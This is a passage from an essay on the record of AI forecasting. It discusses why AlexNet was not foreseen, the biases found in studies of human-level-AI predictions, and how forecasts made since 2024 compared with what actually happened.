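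Branwen also claims that no alternative history was possible, and that even inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference. Computers in the 1970s were indeed too slow for a jump in recognizing photographs. But dropout would have improved digit recognition on the computers of 1989, and more researchers might have joined by 2005 if neural networks had beaten stronger rival methods at recognizing toys. By 2011 groups in Toronto, Switzerland and New York were all close to a breakthrough, so different decisions could probably have moved it by several years, but not by decades.

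### Neglected methods that stayed useless

An obvious objection to Branwen's argument is that the supporters of any failed method can claim it only needs bigger computers, and most of them are wrong. Around 1990, researchers lost interest in expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules, and faster computers have not made them competitive at recognising photographs. Hinton spent years on Boltzmann machines, networks that learn by a random process, but the systems that succeeded don't use them. One reader of Understanding AI's article argued that the conventional wisdom about networks had been right, because none of AlexNet's components worked well until somebody combined them.

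Neglect is therefore no sign of promise. A useful clue would have to be more common among methods that later succeed. Suppose that one neglected method in 20 would become useful with 1,000 times more computing power. Suppose too that 90% of those methods, but only 20% of the hopeless ones, already improve steadily as researchers make them larger. The chance that a method with this pattern will become useful is

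(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a careful person could have thought about neural networks around 2010. By then Cireşan's experiments on MNIST had shown errors falling as networks grew from two hidden layers to five. A one-in-five chance would have justified funding several groups, even if it was still reasonable to expect failure. On this view, the sceptics' mistake was to give networks almost no chance.

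Advice from researchers who turned out to be right is of little use for telling good intuitions from bad ones. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that people with good intuitions should follow them and that it doesn't matter what people with bad intuitions do, but he did not explain how to find out which kind one has.

### The wider record of AI forecasts

The failure to foresee AlexNet was unusual in that the best-known errors in AI forecasting were too optimistic. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced many forecasts to their original sources. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts exaggerate it. For example, Marvin Minsky denied making a much-quoted 1970 prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists,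 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years.

In the collection of forecasts he studied, only three by individuals date from between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the computer scientist David Waltz, and all three estimated when computers would match the brain's computing power. While neural networks rose and fell, almost nobody published dates except those who relied on hardware, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of forecasters who used other methods. The collection also draws heavily on a few sources, with 46 of its 65 forecasts coming from early AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews.

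Armstrong and Sotala analysed a larger set of 95 forecasts and found that people most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. They also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Moravec and Schmidhuber, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

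Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by who had made them:

| Forecasters | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups seem to differ. People trying to build general AI expected it soonest. They may have known more than the others, or chosen the work because they were optimistic.

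The paper's more general points hold despite the error. Forecasters of human-level AI get no feedback, because the event has not happened, and experts in any field do badly without feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish steady work, which people can schedule fairly well, from new insights, which they can't. They criticise forecasts of the type "Moore's law hence AI" for assuming that no insight is needed. The events of 2012 fit this distinction well, since the falling price of arithmetic was predictable years ahead, but nobody could have predicted when dropout would be invented.

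A follow-up study by the same two researchers and a colleague found that explicit models generally did better than experts' judgement, according to Armstrong's summary in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. A model can still be right about the causes and wrong about the date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly from comparisons with brains, and worked out when developers could afford it, with a central date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing that more computation would drive progress, but judges her date about 20 years too late.

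### Forecasts since 2024

If the trouble before 2012 was that most experts had no direct experience of large networks, people closer to the work should have done better since. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
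|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
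| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting political and economic questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. According to Todd, anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast progress quite well.

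Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would fall back halfway to the older trend. He also misjudged how scores rise on a hard test, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A vision researcher in the 2000s could have made a similar mistake to the second one by seeing a network's low score and missing how fast it was improving.

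The ranking gives some support to the idea that being close to the work helps people forecast, but closeness was not enough. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences contributed to the forecast for mathematics, and their median was 28 years too late. Company leaders also differ from other experts because they can see unreleased models and they profit when people expect rapid progress. Habitual optimists will score well in a period of fast progress even without special knowledge, just as they would have scored badly in the 1960s. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion suits his earlier position, although he published the figures that count against him.

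A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. The other four predicted too much too soon, and three of them came from company leaders. The site collects the most widely publicized claims, so it is bound to over-represent bold dates. Its results are compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders tend to predict advances somewhat too early.

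The fourth miss was Hinton's prediction in 2016 that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists, and that the profession would disappear. Ten years later the number of radiologists was still expected to grow. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and only interpreted images. Hinton had been right about neural networks when most of his colleagues were wrong, but this forecast also depended on how hospitals work, which he knew much less about.
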